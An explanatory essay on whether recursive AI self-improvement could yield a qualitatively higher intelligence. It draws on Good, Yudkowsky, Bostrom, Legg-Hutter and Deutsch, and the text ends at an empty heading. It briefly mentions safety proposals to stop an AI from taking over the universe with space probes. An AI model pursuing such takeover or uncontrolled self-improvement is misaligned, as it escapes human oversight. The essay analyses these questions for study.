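# Whether a general AI could improve itself to a qualitatively greater intelligence, and whether anyone would recognise what it lacks

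## What self-improvement means and what is being asked

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which an AI system improves itself or builds a better successor, and the result is better at making further improvements. The mathematician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that such a process would lead to an "intelligence explosion". For half a century it remained a topic for theorists, but Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, names several start-ups working on it and notes that the large AI companies have begun to pursue it too.

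Discussions of self-improvement usually start with a general AI, a system that can learn and perform most intellectual tasks that people can, including AI research. A system that can do AI research can work on AI systems, including itself. Some definitions set a lower bar. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) set it at roughly the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. The median person cannot do AI research, though they expect the first system that clears this bar to be superhuman at many tasks already. A superintelligence is an intellect that far exceeds human performance in almost every field. Under their test, it should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. The experts are limited to 2010 technology so that they cannot win by building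 a superintelligence first.

An intelligence explosion is a rapid, self-amplifying rise in AI ability caused by recursive self-improvement (RSI). Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, have in mind years of advances compressed into months or less. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) uses "singularity" for the hypothetical end state, treating the explosion as the process that leads there and RSI as the mechanism that drives it. One can accept that RSI is possible and still doubt that it would cause an explosion. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, counts a loop as RSI even if it only speeds up progress by some multiple or its gains soon die away. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) notes that many researchers reject the idea of an explosion, yet a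 leading machine-learning conference scheduled a workshop on RSI for 2026.

A seed AI is a system built to improve itself. The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of the subject, who explains it in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) by contrast with human culture. Knowledge makes further knowledge easier to acquire, so culture compounds, but the brain that acquires it has stayed much the same. Yudkowsky calls this weak self-improvement. A seed AI would use its gains to improve the intelligence that produced them.

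In Yudkowsky's account, a seed AI needs some general intelligence before it can usefully work on its own design. He expected human programmers to dominate the early stages, while the AI optimised small parts of itself using simple measures they supplied. Later the AI would contribute significantly, but only the programmers' improvements would open up new regions of possible designs. Later still, the AI's own changes would sometimes do so. A difference in kind could arise at that point, because the AI would no longer be limited to options that the programmers had opened up.

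### Three levels of self-improvement

Plenty of software changes itself, and most of it has nothing to do with an intelligence explosion. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) sorts such software into three levels.

The lowest level is self-modification without improvement. Some computer viruses rewrite their own code so that detection software will not recognise them. The code looks different, but the algorithm does what it did before.

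Improvement within a fixed method comes next. A genetic algorithm produces variants of a candidate solution, scores them with a fitness function, keeps the best and varies those again. The solutions can improve a great deal, but the procedure for varying and scoring them stays as the programmer wrote it. Yampolskiy expects diminishing returns to set in quickly, once the easy gains are gone.

At the top level, the system improves its ability to improve. Yampolskiy knew of no working case in 2015, so his example is hypothetical. A system that buys more memory of the type it already has will run better without becoming better at improving itself. To reach the top level, it would have to engineer a faster type of memory.

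A program can optimise itself without reaching the top level of self-improvement. Yampolskiy describes a program that rewrites other programs to run faster and is then applied to its own source code. The first pass might make it 20% faster and the second 3%, and after a few more passes there is nothing left to gain, because the program can only make code do the same thing in less time.

A more recent survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), separates bounded self-refinement, where a fixed outside standard determines what counts as better, from open-ended RSI, where the system also changes the standard or the mechanism of improvement. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers it covers study the bounded kind. This classification does not quite match the earlier one. An AI that kept getting better at finding ways to speed up its own code, judged only by running time, would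 be improving its ability to improve, but under a fixed standard. This report calls the standard the selection criterion, meaning whatever determines which changes to a system are kept, whether a test score, a proof, a reward or survival itself. Much of the argument about new kinds of intelligence depends on this criterion.

### How current models are made

The AI systems at issue in 2026 have a large language model at their core. This is a neural network, in effect a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Its designers, meaning the people who build, train and test it, begin with pretraining, in which the network predicts each word or word fragment in a vast quantity of text from those before it. An automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the prediction error. The network learns grammar and chemistry to the extent that they lower this error,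 without anyone writing them in. A training run can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues.

Further training follows, and much of it is now reinforcement learning against checkable answers. The model attempts a mathematics problem or a programming task many times, and a checker marks each attempt by comparing the answer with the correct one or running the program's tests. The training procedure then adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. This method reduces the dependence on human text, because the model generates its own attempts, but it requires a way to mark them. Chen and colleagues find that such self-training works in code and mathematics, where answers are checkable, and degrades where they are not. For Chan and colleagues, the key open question about data is how widely the approach generalises; an AI can test a change to a program quickly,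 but progress in biology may have to wait for slower and noisier feedback from the physical world.

The third ingredient is ordinary software around the model, which engineers call the harness or scaffolding. It includes standing instructions, tools such as a code interpreter or web search, stored notes that serve as memory, and rules for when to stop. A model becomes an agent, in the sense that Chen and colleagues use, when the harness runs it in a loop so that it acts, receives the result and acts again, instead of halting after one answer.

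Each ingredient has its own selection criterion. Pretraining uses prediction error, reinforcement learning uses the checker's score, and changes to the harness are judged by whatever test an engineer or agent runs before adopting them.

### A program that rewrites itself and a laboratory that builds the next model

The word "self" suggests a program that edits its own source code, and something like this exists. An agent runs inside a harness made of text and code that both people and the agent can read, which is why Chen and colleagues regard an agent editing its own harness as the most concrete form of an agent rewriting itself. But such an edit does not change the model's weights. To get a different model, somebody has to train one, which takes data, computing power and often months.

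The loop that AI companies are working on therefore runs mostly through the laboratory. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records that AI tools now routinely write training code, help to design hardware and generate synthetic training data. People and automated tests judge the results, and the new model that emerges takes over the old model's share of the work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that recursive improvement can operate through an arrangement of AI agents, humans, automated evaluators and computers, with no single program rewriting itself. The process is recursive if the gains of one cycle add to the capacity for the next, which a better component alone does not guarantee.

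An AI can build another AI without this being recursive self-improvement. Conitzer, working as an ordinary user, asked an AI system to train as large a language model as it could from scratch. He gave it no detailed instructions, and it did so without further help. He then asked it to improve the small model, and it tried and evaluated a range of changes, apparently with some success. The result was still far weaker than the system that made it, because an ordinary user gets little computing power and scale matters a great deal. The experiment therefore shows only that AI can carry out many of the steps of AI development.

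Successors can also improve in different ways. Genewein and colleagues distinguish better code and designs, better data, and a better division of labour among many AI systems. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, shogi and Go, improved through better data. Its design stayed fixed while each round of search produced data for the next version to learn from.

Writers disagree about whether a process that involves people counts as self-improvement. Yampolskiy classes human scientists working with AI tools as indirect RSI, but says this is not really self-improvement while the scientists remain unenhanced. Ord's usage covers everything from humans doing almost all of the work to humans doing none. The wider usage seems better here, because a laboratory using AI to improve AI could in principle produce anything that a self-editing program could. In judging whether the process could lead to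 a qualitatively greater intelligence, it matters more which parts change from cycle to cycle and which stay the same. For example, a laboratory may replace its model every few months but keep judging each new one by the same tests.

### Three questions

At an event held by the AI-safety nonprofit FAR.AI in October 2026, one working group tried to list the conditions under which it would make sense to proceed with recursive self-improvement (RSI). Conitzer, who took part, reports that the proposals ranged from repairing weaknesses in computer security to making sure that the AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. He attributes this range to people picturing different kinds of AI. Some imagined today's AI with much more power. Others imagined AI that runs factories and robots but reasons in terms people can follow, or AI that conceives of the world in a way people cannot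 follow at all. He is not sure that anyone has thought much about which of these successful RSI would produce.

Part of the confusion comes from running together questions that have separate answers.

Whether the loop keeps going depends on how quickly the system gets better at finding improvements and how quickly improvements get harder to find. If the difficulty grows faster than the ability, the process stalls. The most dramatic case is self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or computing power.

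The question is whether the loop leads to qualitatively greater intelligence or only to more of the same. Intelligence is qualitatively greater if it has abilities that a lesser thinker could not match with any practical amount of extra time, copies, notes or tools. The usual definitions of superintelligence do not distinguish the two, because they are based on what a system achieves. A system might outperform ten thousand experts through speed, memory and number of copies alone. Genewein and colleagues raise the possibility that the superhuman performance of systems trained on human concepts would come only from these advantages.

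Could the system or its designers identify a missing capability, meaning an ability that the system lacks and would need to reach a higher kind of intelligence? To look for it deliberately, someone must have at least a rough idea of what it is, or a test that would detect it. Yampolskiy lists how a system could test for intelligence above its own level as an unsolved problem.

An invented example shows how different these questions are. Suppose a laboratory has a fixed stock of computers running AI researchers that are as good as its human ones. They spend twelve months finding a way to run the same system with half the computing power, so the laboratory can now run twice as many copies. Twice as many researchers find the next halving in six months, and the one after that takes three. If nothing gets in the way, ten rounds take just under two years and leave 1,024 copies running for every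 one at the start. The loop has kept going and accelerated without outside help.

Each of those copies has exactly the same abilities as the first. The growth curve doesn't show whether a thousand of them could reach ideas that one could never reach, however much time and paper it had. This is again the question of whether the improvement is one of kind. The curve also doesn't show what the system lacks. Each round selected for the same test score at half the cost, so if an ability is missing from both the system and the test, none of the ten rounds will reveal its absence.

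The case is close to what the standard growth models describe. In the models Ord examines, the amount of AI research labour equals computing power multiplied by efficiency, and efficiency is what grows. He points out that this is a model of an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion, and that we still lack a model of an actual intelligence explosion. He also treats it as something of a lower bound, because the AIs doing the research could at any point work on making their successors more intelligent instead of more efficient. That is a fair point, and it leaves open the possibility of a new kind of intelligence without giving a reason to expect one.

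A "no" to the first question settles just as little. Conitzer describes a loop that stops after producing somewhat better AI of the same kind, which is perhaps the natural way to picture failure. But a loop could also stall after a single round that added an ability no number of copies of the earlier system could have matched.

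## What would count as qualitatively greater intelligence

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three forms that a mind far beyond ours could take. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing mind. A quality superintelligence is the only one of the three that involves a difference of kind. It can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice, and it need not be faster or better at the work they can do.

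A mind could still achieve a lot through speed alone. *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading guide to Bostrom's chapter, repeats his estimate that electronic components are ten million times faster than neurons. A mind sped up by that full factor would do a year of thinking in about three seconds. Adding more minds helps less reliably. In the guide's example, a person running at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side finish only a little sooner than one person would. A group also has to divide up the task and spend effort communicating. Groups do bring together people with different knowledge, but a single fast mind could try varied approaches in turn.

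Bostrom also distinguishes direct from indirect reach, which matters for recursive self-improvement (RSI). A system's direct reach covers the tasks it can do itself, and its indirect reach also includes what it could do by first building another system. He thinks the three forms differ in direct reach but have the same indirect reach, because each could eventually produce the others. If so, fast AI researchers that think just as people do could still build a successor that thinks differently.

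### A working test

The earlier definition of qualitatively greater intelligence can also serve as a working test for a single ability. An ability is of a higher kind, relative to a given thinker, if no practical amount of extra time, copies of the thinker, notes or tools would close the gap. The result depends a lot on what counts as practical. A pocket calculator's skill at multiplication is not of a higher kind relative to an adult, because an adult with pencil and paper can multiply two six-digit numbers in a few minutes, even though the calculator does it instantly.

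The best-known example on the other side is a dog. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) used "weak superhumanity" for a human-equivalent mind that simply runs faster. Strong superhumanity would be something more, though he found it hard to say what. He asked whether a dog's mind, sped up enormously, would reach a single human insight after living through a thousand years. Presumably it would not. Copies don't seem to help either, since many millions of dogs have lived alongside people for thousands of years and none has proved a theorem. Dogs also can't use notes, because they can't read or write. So the ability to prove theorems is of a higher kind than a dog's abilities.

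Vinge added in an aside that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up. The rewiring would supply the new ability, and the speed would multiply it. A self-improvement loop that only makes the same system more efficient adds speed without supplying a new ability.

In *Genius dogs*, an earlier mailing-list post, Bostrom (1997) starts from the fact that a person with enough scrap paper, time and patience can carry out the steps of a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. If whatever a superintelligence does is computable, a person could in principle reproduce it by hand. He then replaces the person with twenty poodles. Trainers teach them to respond to coloured lights by pushing with a paw, which is all that the basic operations require. Engineers copy the dogs' brains into an enormous computer, where the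 simulated dogs run up and down a virtual tape and carry out the instructions written on it. The majority's response counts as the output, and any dog that disagrees gets a virtual electric shock. With the right program on the tape, the dogs as a group perform feats of genius.

The poodle example shows why the test needs the word "practical". A language model with a hundred billion weights needs roughly two hundred billion additions and multiplications to produce one word fragment. A person doing one per second without a break would take more than six thousand years. Without a time limit, no computable ability would be of a higher kind relative to any thinker that can follow simple instructions.

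They also show that the test needs a rule about tools. The dogs don't understand what they are computing, and someone else had to supply the program. If a tool may already contain the ability being tested, a child with a chess program would count as a grandmaster. Tools must therefore help the thinker do the thinking. A more capable successor does not count as a tool. If it did, any thinker able to build its own superior would count as that superior's equal, and by Bostrom's point about indirect reach there would be no differences of kind. Genewein and colleagues had the same problem in mind when they restricted their imaginary human experts to the technology of 2010.

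### A thousand average mathematicians

It is harder to say whether a large group of average mathematicians could match one exceptional mathematician. They can usually follow the exceptional mathematician's proof once it appears, but they might be unable to find it themselves.

Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose that at each step of a proof an exceptional mathematician can narrow the options to two promising moves, and an average one to three. If the proof takes ten steps, the exceptional mathematician has 1,024 sequences to consider and the average one about 59,000. A thousand average mathematicians who split the work will finish well ahead. If the proof takes forty steps, the average mathematician has about eleven million times as many sequences to consider as the exceptional one. Even if a thousand average mathematicians split the work, each still has about eleven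 thousand times as many. The extra people can easily make up for a modest difference in judgement when the proof is short, but not when it is long.

Real mathematicians don't search through sequences like this, but the same pattern appears in computing. Genewein and colleagues point out that adding computing power to brute-force search fails in nearly every realistic domain, including chess, and that the advances came from searching more efficiently. The example of the mathematicians also leaves out learning. If a few years of training would teach the average mathematicians to discard the third move, then they only lacked time, and the difference was one of degree.

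History does not settle whether genius is a separate kind of intelligence. One commenter on *Superintelligence 5* notes that Europe in 1700 had fewer than 200 million people and only a tiny fraction of today's number of intellectuals, yet it had Newton. We have perhaps a thousand times as many trained composers as eighteenth-century Vienna, but not a thousand Mozarts. He blames organisation, because people in a field can only follow so much work, however many join it. Another commenter, a physicist, thinks earlier scientists took the easier discoveries. The first experiments on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, needed little more than a flake on a surface with a few wires attached. Within years, a publishable result required exceptionally clean layered stacks. Either explanation fits the record without requiring a separate kind of intelligence. It is safer to assume that the two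 mathematicians differ in degree until someone finds a result that ordinary mathematicians could not have reached with any amount of training and help.

### Chimpanzees and people

A two-year-old child cannot do algebra, and neither can a chimpanzee. Fifteen years of schooling will usually change this for the child, while no amount of teaching has done so for a chimpanzee. By the working test, then, algebra is out of a young child's reach only for want of time, but it is an ability of a higher kind relative to the chimpanzee. This comparison is the main reason for thinking that higher kinds of intelligence exist at all, and one can set it out as an argument about what might lie above us:

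1. The human and chimpanzee lines separated only a few million years ago, and the two brains have most of their design in common.
2. People have abilities, such as doing science, that chimpanzees could not match with any practical amount of time, copies, notes or tools.
3. So a fairly small change in the design of a mind can produce intelligence of a higher kind.
4. Nothing shows that the human mind is the last point at which this can happen.
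5. So a fairly small change to a mind like ours might produce a higher kind again.

The physicist David Deutsch rejects the conclusion because he denies that there is any higher kind of intelligence than human intelligence. Others accept that people differ in kind from chimpanzees but doubt that the conclusion follows.

It is also unclear how small the change was. The Los Angeles Times article *‘Cultural intelligence’ gives toddlers advantage over chimps* puts the human brain at roughly three times the size of the chimpanzee's and the split between the two lines at four to seven million years ago. This difference in size may still count as qualitative, because the test does not allow a bigger brain as an aid, and three chimpanzees together do not match one person's intelligence. Making a single mind larger may therefore produce a new kind of intelligence even where adding more minds of the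 old size would not. For AI, this means that training a bigger model is a different experiment from running more copies of an existing one.

#### How much of the gap is culture?

Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist at Harvard, thinks that people overrate the individual brain. He attributes human brilliance to sharing information within communities and across generations (Harvard Magazine, 2023). In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) argue that social learning was essential to humans occupying a wider range than any other land species, which is usually explained by our having the brainpower to work things out. If they are right, the second premise above compares one animal with a whole civilisation, since a person who grew up alone would not do science either.

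In a supporting experiment, Esther Herrmann and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology in Leipzig tested 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. The 15 tasks covered physical and social problems, according to *Collective Brains* (2016), a summary of Henrich's book on the subject. The apes did almost as well as the children on space, quantities, tool use and causality, according to a profile of Henrich by CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, but the children were far ahead in social learning.

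This result supports Henrich on where the difference lies, but it does not show that the difference is only cultural. The children's advantage was an individual ability to learn from other people. That ability lets a person use a library, which a chimpanzee cannot do. Because the children were tested so young, the experiment also provides little evidence about how much later differences come from teaching and how much from continued brain growth. It does show a risk in designing tests, since a battery covering only space, quantity, tools and causality would have given the two species similar scores and missed the ability that mattered most.

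Bostrom cites isolated hunter-gatherer bands as evidence that the individual brain accounts for humans' advantage over other animals. These bands aren't part of a large collective intelligence, yet their skills far exceed those of other animals. One reply, suggested by Henrich's examples, is that the bands also rely on knowledge built up over generations. Sir John Franklin and his 128 officers and crew died after ice trapped them off King William Island, in an Arctic region where Inuit had lived for centuries. They had the same kind of brain as the Inuit but lacked their knowledge of the region. The case shows that culture makes an enormous difference between groups of people, but it doesn't show whether chimpanzees could have acquired such knowledge.

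A small improvement in copying might greatly expand what a group can do. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* cites work on how skills pass from one animal or person to the next. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90% of the time, the chain breaks on average at the tenth copy. At 95% it breaks at the twentieth, and at 99% at the hundredth. At some level of accuracy, a group starts to gain skills faster than it loses them, and its knowledge accumulates. The ability to copy has changed only in degree, yet the group can now do things that no practical number of slightly worse copiers could. By the working test this is a difference of kind, which seems right, since the test concerns what a thinker can do and not how the ability came about.

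The role of culture weakens the step from the third premise to the conclusion. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* argues that the abilities of ancestral humans rose smoothly, and that the sharp jump came when knowledge began to accumulate across generations instead of being lost when each person died. AI research has no comparable store of wasted learning to recover, and current models already train on what people have written down. If cultural accumulation was what separated us from chimpanzees, AI has already inherited it and cannot gain it again. Something else may produce another such jump, but the human case would no longer be evidence that one is close.

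#### What evolution was selecting for

Paul Christiano, an AI-alignment researcher, gives a different reply in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argues that evolution was hardly selecting chimpanzees for science, technology or the accumulation of culture, because their success depended mostly on other things. We should therefore expect that simple changes could make chimpanzees much better at science. AI developers, by contrast, try to make their systems useful at every stage, so usefulness should rise more steadily.

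His argument is about how abruptly AI will improve, but it also bears on differences of kind. On his account, a small change had such a large effect in our ancestors because evolution had not been selecting for the relevant abilities. Where an ability is being selected for, the easy improvements have probably been made already. This does not affect the second premise, since people can still do things that chimpanzees cannot, but it makes a small change to an AI less likely to open up a comparable gap.

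Yudkowsky disagrees, replying in a published discussion (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021) that evolution wasn't selecting humans for nuclear engineering either. It selected for chipping handaxes, making water pouches and outwitting other humans, and the resulting brain was general enough to build a nuclear plant. He takes this to show that some small changes to a mind add many abilities at once, regardless of what was being selected for. He grants that progress should look somewhat different when developers aim for generality directly.

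It also matters whether developers select for the right thing. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* suggests that probably no one would have predicted huge gains from cultural learning in chimpanzees before seeing an example. It gives about 50% to the claim that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, but only 30% to the claim that people will keep pursuing every simple and powerful change to their AI systems. It describes these as rough personal estimates. Christiano's reply works only for abilities that developers are measuring or can see the use of. An ability that no test rewards may get little direct selection, much like scientific ability among chimpanzees.

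The comparison gives us one good example of a higher kind of intelligence, which is enough to show that such a thing can exist. It is therefore only weak evidence for a further kind above ours, and weaker evidence still that such a kind is a small change away.

### What a single score can hide

Perhaps a general measure of intelligence would do better than analogies with animals. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed the best-known one in 2007. An agent, in their sense, is anything that takes actions and receives observations and rewards in return, and an environment is whatever it interacts with. Their score for an agent π is

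$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

V is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that would reproduce it. The sum runs over every environment a computer could simulate. Each additional bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most.

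A toy world has just two environments, one with K = 3 and a weight of 1/8, and the other with K = 10 and a weight of 1/1,024. The second environment requires an ability that the first does not, such as planning with a concept that some agents cannot form.

| Agent | Reward at K = 3 | Reward at K = 10 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lacks the ability | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1125 |
| Has the ability | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1134 |
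| Lacks it, slightly better at the easy task | 0.907 | 0 | 0.1134 |

Gaining the ability raises the score by less than 1%. The third agent gets the same score, to four decimal places, by becoming very slightly better at something it could already do. Someone who saw only the scores could not tell which agent had gained a new ability.

A new kind of ability would help in many environments. If a hundred environments with K = 10 all required it, the gain would be about 0.088, which nobody would overlook. But many small improvements of the ordinary sort could produce a gain of the same size. A higher score shows that the agent does better on average, but it doesn't show whether a lesser agent could have caught up with more time or more copies.

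The weights also depend on the choice of programming language, because the length of the shortest program varies between languages. A language with a ready-made command for the second environment would make that environment one of the simplest. Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, explain that theorists often ignore this because translating between languages adds only a fixed length to each program, but they accept that it may matter in practice. With only two environments, the choice of language could reverse the ranking of two agents that are good at different things.

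### A continuum and differences of kind

Genewein and colleagues use the Legg–Hutter score as a background idea. They do not try to calculate it, which would be impossible because no program can compute K in general. The score lets them think of intelligence as a continuum from human-level AI through superintelligence to a theoretical maximum, an agent called AIXI. AIXI treats every computable environment as a hypothesis, gives simpler hypotheses more weight, updates the weights as observations come in, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No agent can get a higher Legg–Hutter score, but AIXI is also incomputable, so real systems can only approximate it.

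The toy example shows that a continuum can contain differences of kind, since the second agent has an ability that the first lacks entirely, yet both sit on the same scale. The resources needed can also rise so steeply along the scale that one system could never catch up with another. Genewein and colleagues note that some algorithms approach AIXI as they get more computing power, but the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of it for steady gains in intelligence. Such an algorithm is rather like Bostrom's poodles, in that it would eventually reach a given level of intelligence, but too slowly to be of practical use.

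They characterise superintelligence as superhuman ability across virtually all domains that matter to people, which rules out specialists such as the Go program AlphaGo but does not require a different kind of intelligence. The system should outperform their imaginary organisation of experts, perhaps working ten times faster, and may consist of millions of copies. They also consider a stricter definition, under which adding a large group of people to a superintelligent system would make almost no difference to its performance. They set this definition aside, but it would not have required a new kind of intelligence either, because people might have nothing to add simply because they were too slow.

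The advantages Genewein and colleagues list for digital minds are mostly ones of speed and number. Digital minds can read and think faster, hold more in memory, move to better hardware, make exact copies of themselves and share what they learn. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that billions of human-level systems, each running far faster than a person, would amount to superintelligence. In Bostrom's terms, these systems would be a speed and collective superintelligence, but not a quality superintelligence.

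They leave open whether enough growth in quantity would lead to a leap in quality. More computing power may be enough for some classes of problem and nearly useless for others, where progress depends on finding a good shortcut. They also say that a new design might overcome limits built into current ones, but that nobody can forecast this. A research institute can solve problems that no single person could, partly because its members know different things, and nobody yet knows how much a group of identical models would gain from working together.

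Genewein and colleagues discuss an argument suggesting that digital minds could differ in kind from human minds without being superior to them. The computer scientist Neil Lawrence points out that people can think far more than they can say, so they have to build compact models of the world and of each other to communicate at all. A machine that receives and sends data very quickly doesn't face this constraint, so it might form quite different abstractions or never learn to form deep ones. Genewein and colleagues reply that training on human writing seems to pass on human abstractions to some degree, but they leave open whether that is enough.

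## The claim that no higher kind of intelligence exists

David Deutsch, who founded the theory of quantum computing, thinks that no intelligence could exceed ours in the way ours exceeds a chimpanzee's. He argues for this in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) from a fact about computers. If he is right, recursive self-improvement (RSI) could produce minds that think faster or know more than people, but not minds with ideas that people couldn't understand.

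### Computational universality

A pocket calculator does only the tasks its makers built into it, whereas a general-purpose computer can do any task for which someone can write a program, including tasks nobody had thought of when it was made. In 1936 Alan Turing described a single machine that can do this with a few very simple operations. It stores a description of another machine, then repeatedly looks up what that machine would do next and records the result. A laptop can imitate a 1980s games console in much the same way, and the console could imitate the laptop if it had enough extra memory and time.

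Computer scientists call this property universality. Any program that runs on one universal computer will run on every other, given enough memory and time, so they all have the same repertoire. Some tasks are outside it. For example, Turing proved that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop. A more advanced machine does not extend the repertoire. In 1985 Deutsch showed that a universal quantum computer could do some tasks faster than any ordinary computer, but could compute only what an ordinary one could eventually compute.

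People can run programs as well. Turing based his machine on a person following rules with pencil and paper, which is also how he and Alonzo Church worked, as Nielsen notes in *Interesting problems*. In an article on the Oxford Martin School website, Deutsch writes that computation can in principle emulate anything physical objects do, in as much detail as anyone wants. Brains are physical objects, so he concludes that general AI must be possible.

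### Deutsch's argument

The online discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes the main passages of the book, and Deutsch went through the reasoning again in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (Patel, *David Deutsch*). One can set it out like this:

1. A human brain is a universal computer. Apart from limits on speed and memory, it can run any program.
2. People can extend their speed and memory as far as any other thinker can, using writing, computers and eventually brain implants.
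3. People already have a program for creating explanations, and it can reach any explanation that exists.
4. So another mind could be faster, remember more or know more, but it could not understand anything that people could never understand.

The first two premises concern hardware. Deutsch argues that if certain thoughts needed a special part of the brain, which other beings have and we lack, that part could only be another computer. It would connect to the rest of the brain through electrical and chemical signals, and an artificial device that sent the same signals would do the same job. A person born without whatever produces mathematical insight could therefore have it added.

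Deutsch offers less support for the third premise, which concerns software. He tentatively assumes that the abilities that make someone a person all arrived in a single jump in our ancestors, and he knows of no plausible argument that they come at separate levels. This assumption is hard to check because he also thinks that nobody can yet specify what sets human brains apart the way one specifies other programs (quoted in *Creative blocks*).

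Deutsch accepts that people differ in kind from chimpanzees. In *Surviving the Cosmos*, an interview by Sam Harris (2016), he guesses that a chimpanzee's brain has enough room for the human program, though only surgery on a tiny scale could put it there. On this view, a change of program turned one kind of mind into another. A self-improving AI also changes its own program, so Deutsch's conclusion holds only if just one change can produce a new kind of mind and people have already made it.

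Harris finds it striking that we have only barely crossed the line. He imagines a plague in 1850 that killed everyone with an IQ over 100 and left descendants who could never have invented the computer. Deutsch replies that nearly all of human history looked like this, because people had the capacity for science but their culture kept them from using it. Another possible reply is that the first species to cross a threshold will usually be only barely across it. Being barely across need not matter, since a computer that is barely universal has the same repertoire as the newest one.

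Patel asks whether all people share this universality, citing a survey in which 21% to 24% of American adults could not do tasks such as finding the expiry date on a driving licence. Deutsch says even these adults could learn quantum computing, unless they have serious brain damage. He says a person from a culture without logic or physics would have to learn far more than a language, but the obstacle would still be software. Patel points out that the IQ scores of identical twins raised apart correlate at about 0.8, which suggests that something inborn matters. Neither the survey nor the twin correlation settles the question, because test scores measure what people can do now, not what they could eventually learn.

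### How much speed can make up for

The first two premises allow differences only in speed and memory, but these can be enormous. Deutsch accepts that some versions of the travelling-salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of cities, would take us longer than the age of the universe to solve.

Suppose a lock has a row of n switches, and only one combination of settings opens it. Each extra switch doubles the number of combinations, so there are 2ⁿ. The table shows how long it takes to try them all.

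| Switches | Combinations | At a billion tries a second | At a million times that speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 1 billion | 1 second | a millionth of a second |
| 50 | about 1 million billion | 13 days | 1 second |
| 100 | about 10³⁰ | 40 trillion years | 40 million years |

The faster machine can search a lock with 50 switches in the time the slower one needs for 30. A million is roughly 2²⁰, so a million-fold speed-up always adds about 20 switches. Using a million of the faster machines adds another 20 at best. Together they would still need about forty years to search a lock with 100 switches.

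A brilliant mind that tried every combination would get stuck too, so it would need a different method. Suppose it noticed a feature of the lock's design that let it set each switch separately. A hundred switches would then take at most two hundred tries, which a person could manage in an afternoon. Someone who never thought of this method could not make up for it with any practical amount of speed or number of helpers. By the working test, opening the lock would be an ability of a higher kind relative to that person.

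Deutsch has a good reply: a method is knowledge, and people can learn it. Once someone explains how the lock works, the gap closes. But universality guarantees only that a person could carry out the method, not that they would ever find it. Trying programs one by one won't help, because the number of possible programs also doubles with every extra bit of length. The third premise, that people can always find or learn the better method, therefore matters a great deal.

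Quantum computers are a real example of this. An ordinary computer can simulate a quantum one, but the known methods generally need about twice the resources for each additional quantum bit. Both machines can compute the same things, but some tasks that are practical on a quantum computer may never be practical on an ordinary one.

### The pen-and-paper case

Suppose that a person with unlimited time and paper runs a superior mind's program by hand, much as Bostrom's poodles did. The person follows the rules without knowing what any of the symbols mean, and the symbols eventually spell out an explanation of something no human has ever explained. Does the person understand the explanation?

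It seems clear that a person can follow rules that produce good answers without understanding those answers. The philosopher John Searle made a similar point in 1980 by imagining someone who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese well by following a rulebook. Searle wanted to show that running a program is not enough for understanding of any kind. Perhaps he was wrong, and the whole arrangement of person, rules and paper understands Chinese, but one can believe that and still agree that the person has not learned it.

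Deutsch quotes Einstein's remark that "my pencil and I are more clever than I" to show how tools extend a mind. A commenter on *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* replies that the pencil helped Einstein because he could read back what he had written and reason further with it. The commenter contrasts this with teaching a kindergarten child to manipulate the symbols of Boolean logic. The child might do every step correctly without knowing what it was for. If he forgot the steps, he could not work them out again and might not notice the loss.

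Deutsch's own account of understanding supports the commenter. In his earlier book *The Fabric of Reality*, he writes that understanding depends on having the right concepts and explanations, not on knowing a lot of facts. The person with the pencil has a complete record of the superior mind's thinking but lacks the concepts.

So Deutsch needs a further premise to get from universal computation to universal understanding, and he does not try to do without one. Another participant in the discussion points out that Deutsch treats being a universal explainer as something more than being a universal computer. He claims that the person could put the pencil down and learn what the superior mind knows. The pen-and-paper case does not refute that claim, but it shows that Turing's work does not support it.

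Michie (1985) discusses a comprehensive table of chess positions that the computer scientist Ken Thompson had generated. The table gave right answers without understanding. Nothing in it corresponded to the goals, risks and themes that masters use to think about the game, so a player could look up a winning move and have no idea why it won. Michie wanted engineers to build a "conceptual interface" so that people and machines could share knowledge in a form that people grasp. The table has no understanding to share, so it is not a superior mind. If an AI had concepts of its own, such an interface would have to translate them into ours, and Deutsch and his critics disagree about whether that is always possible.

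### Minds with limits

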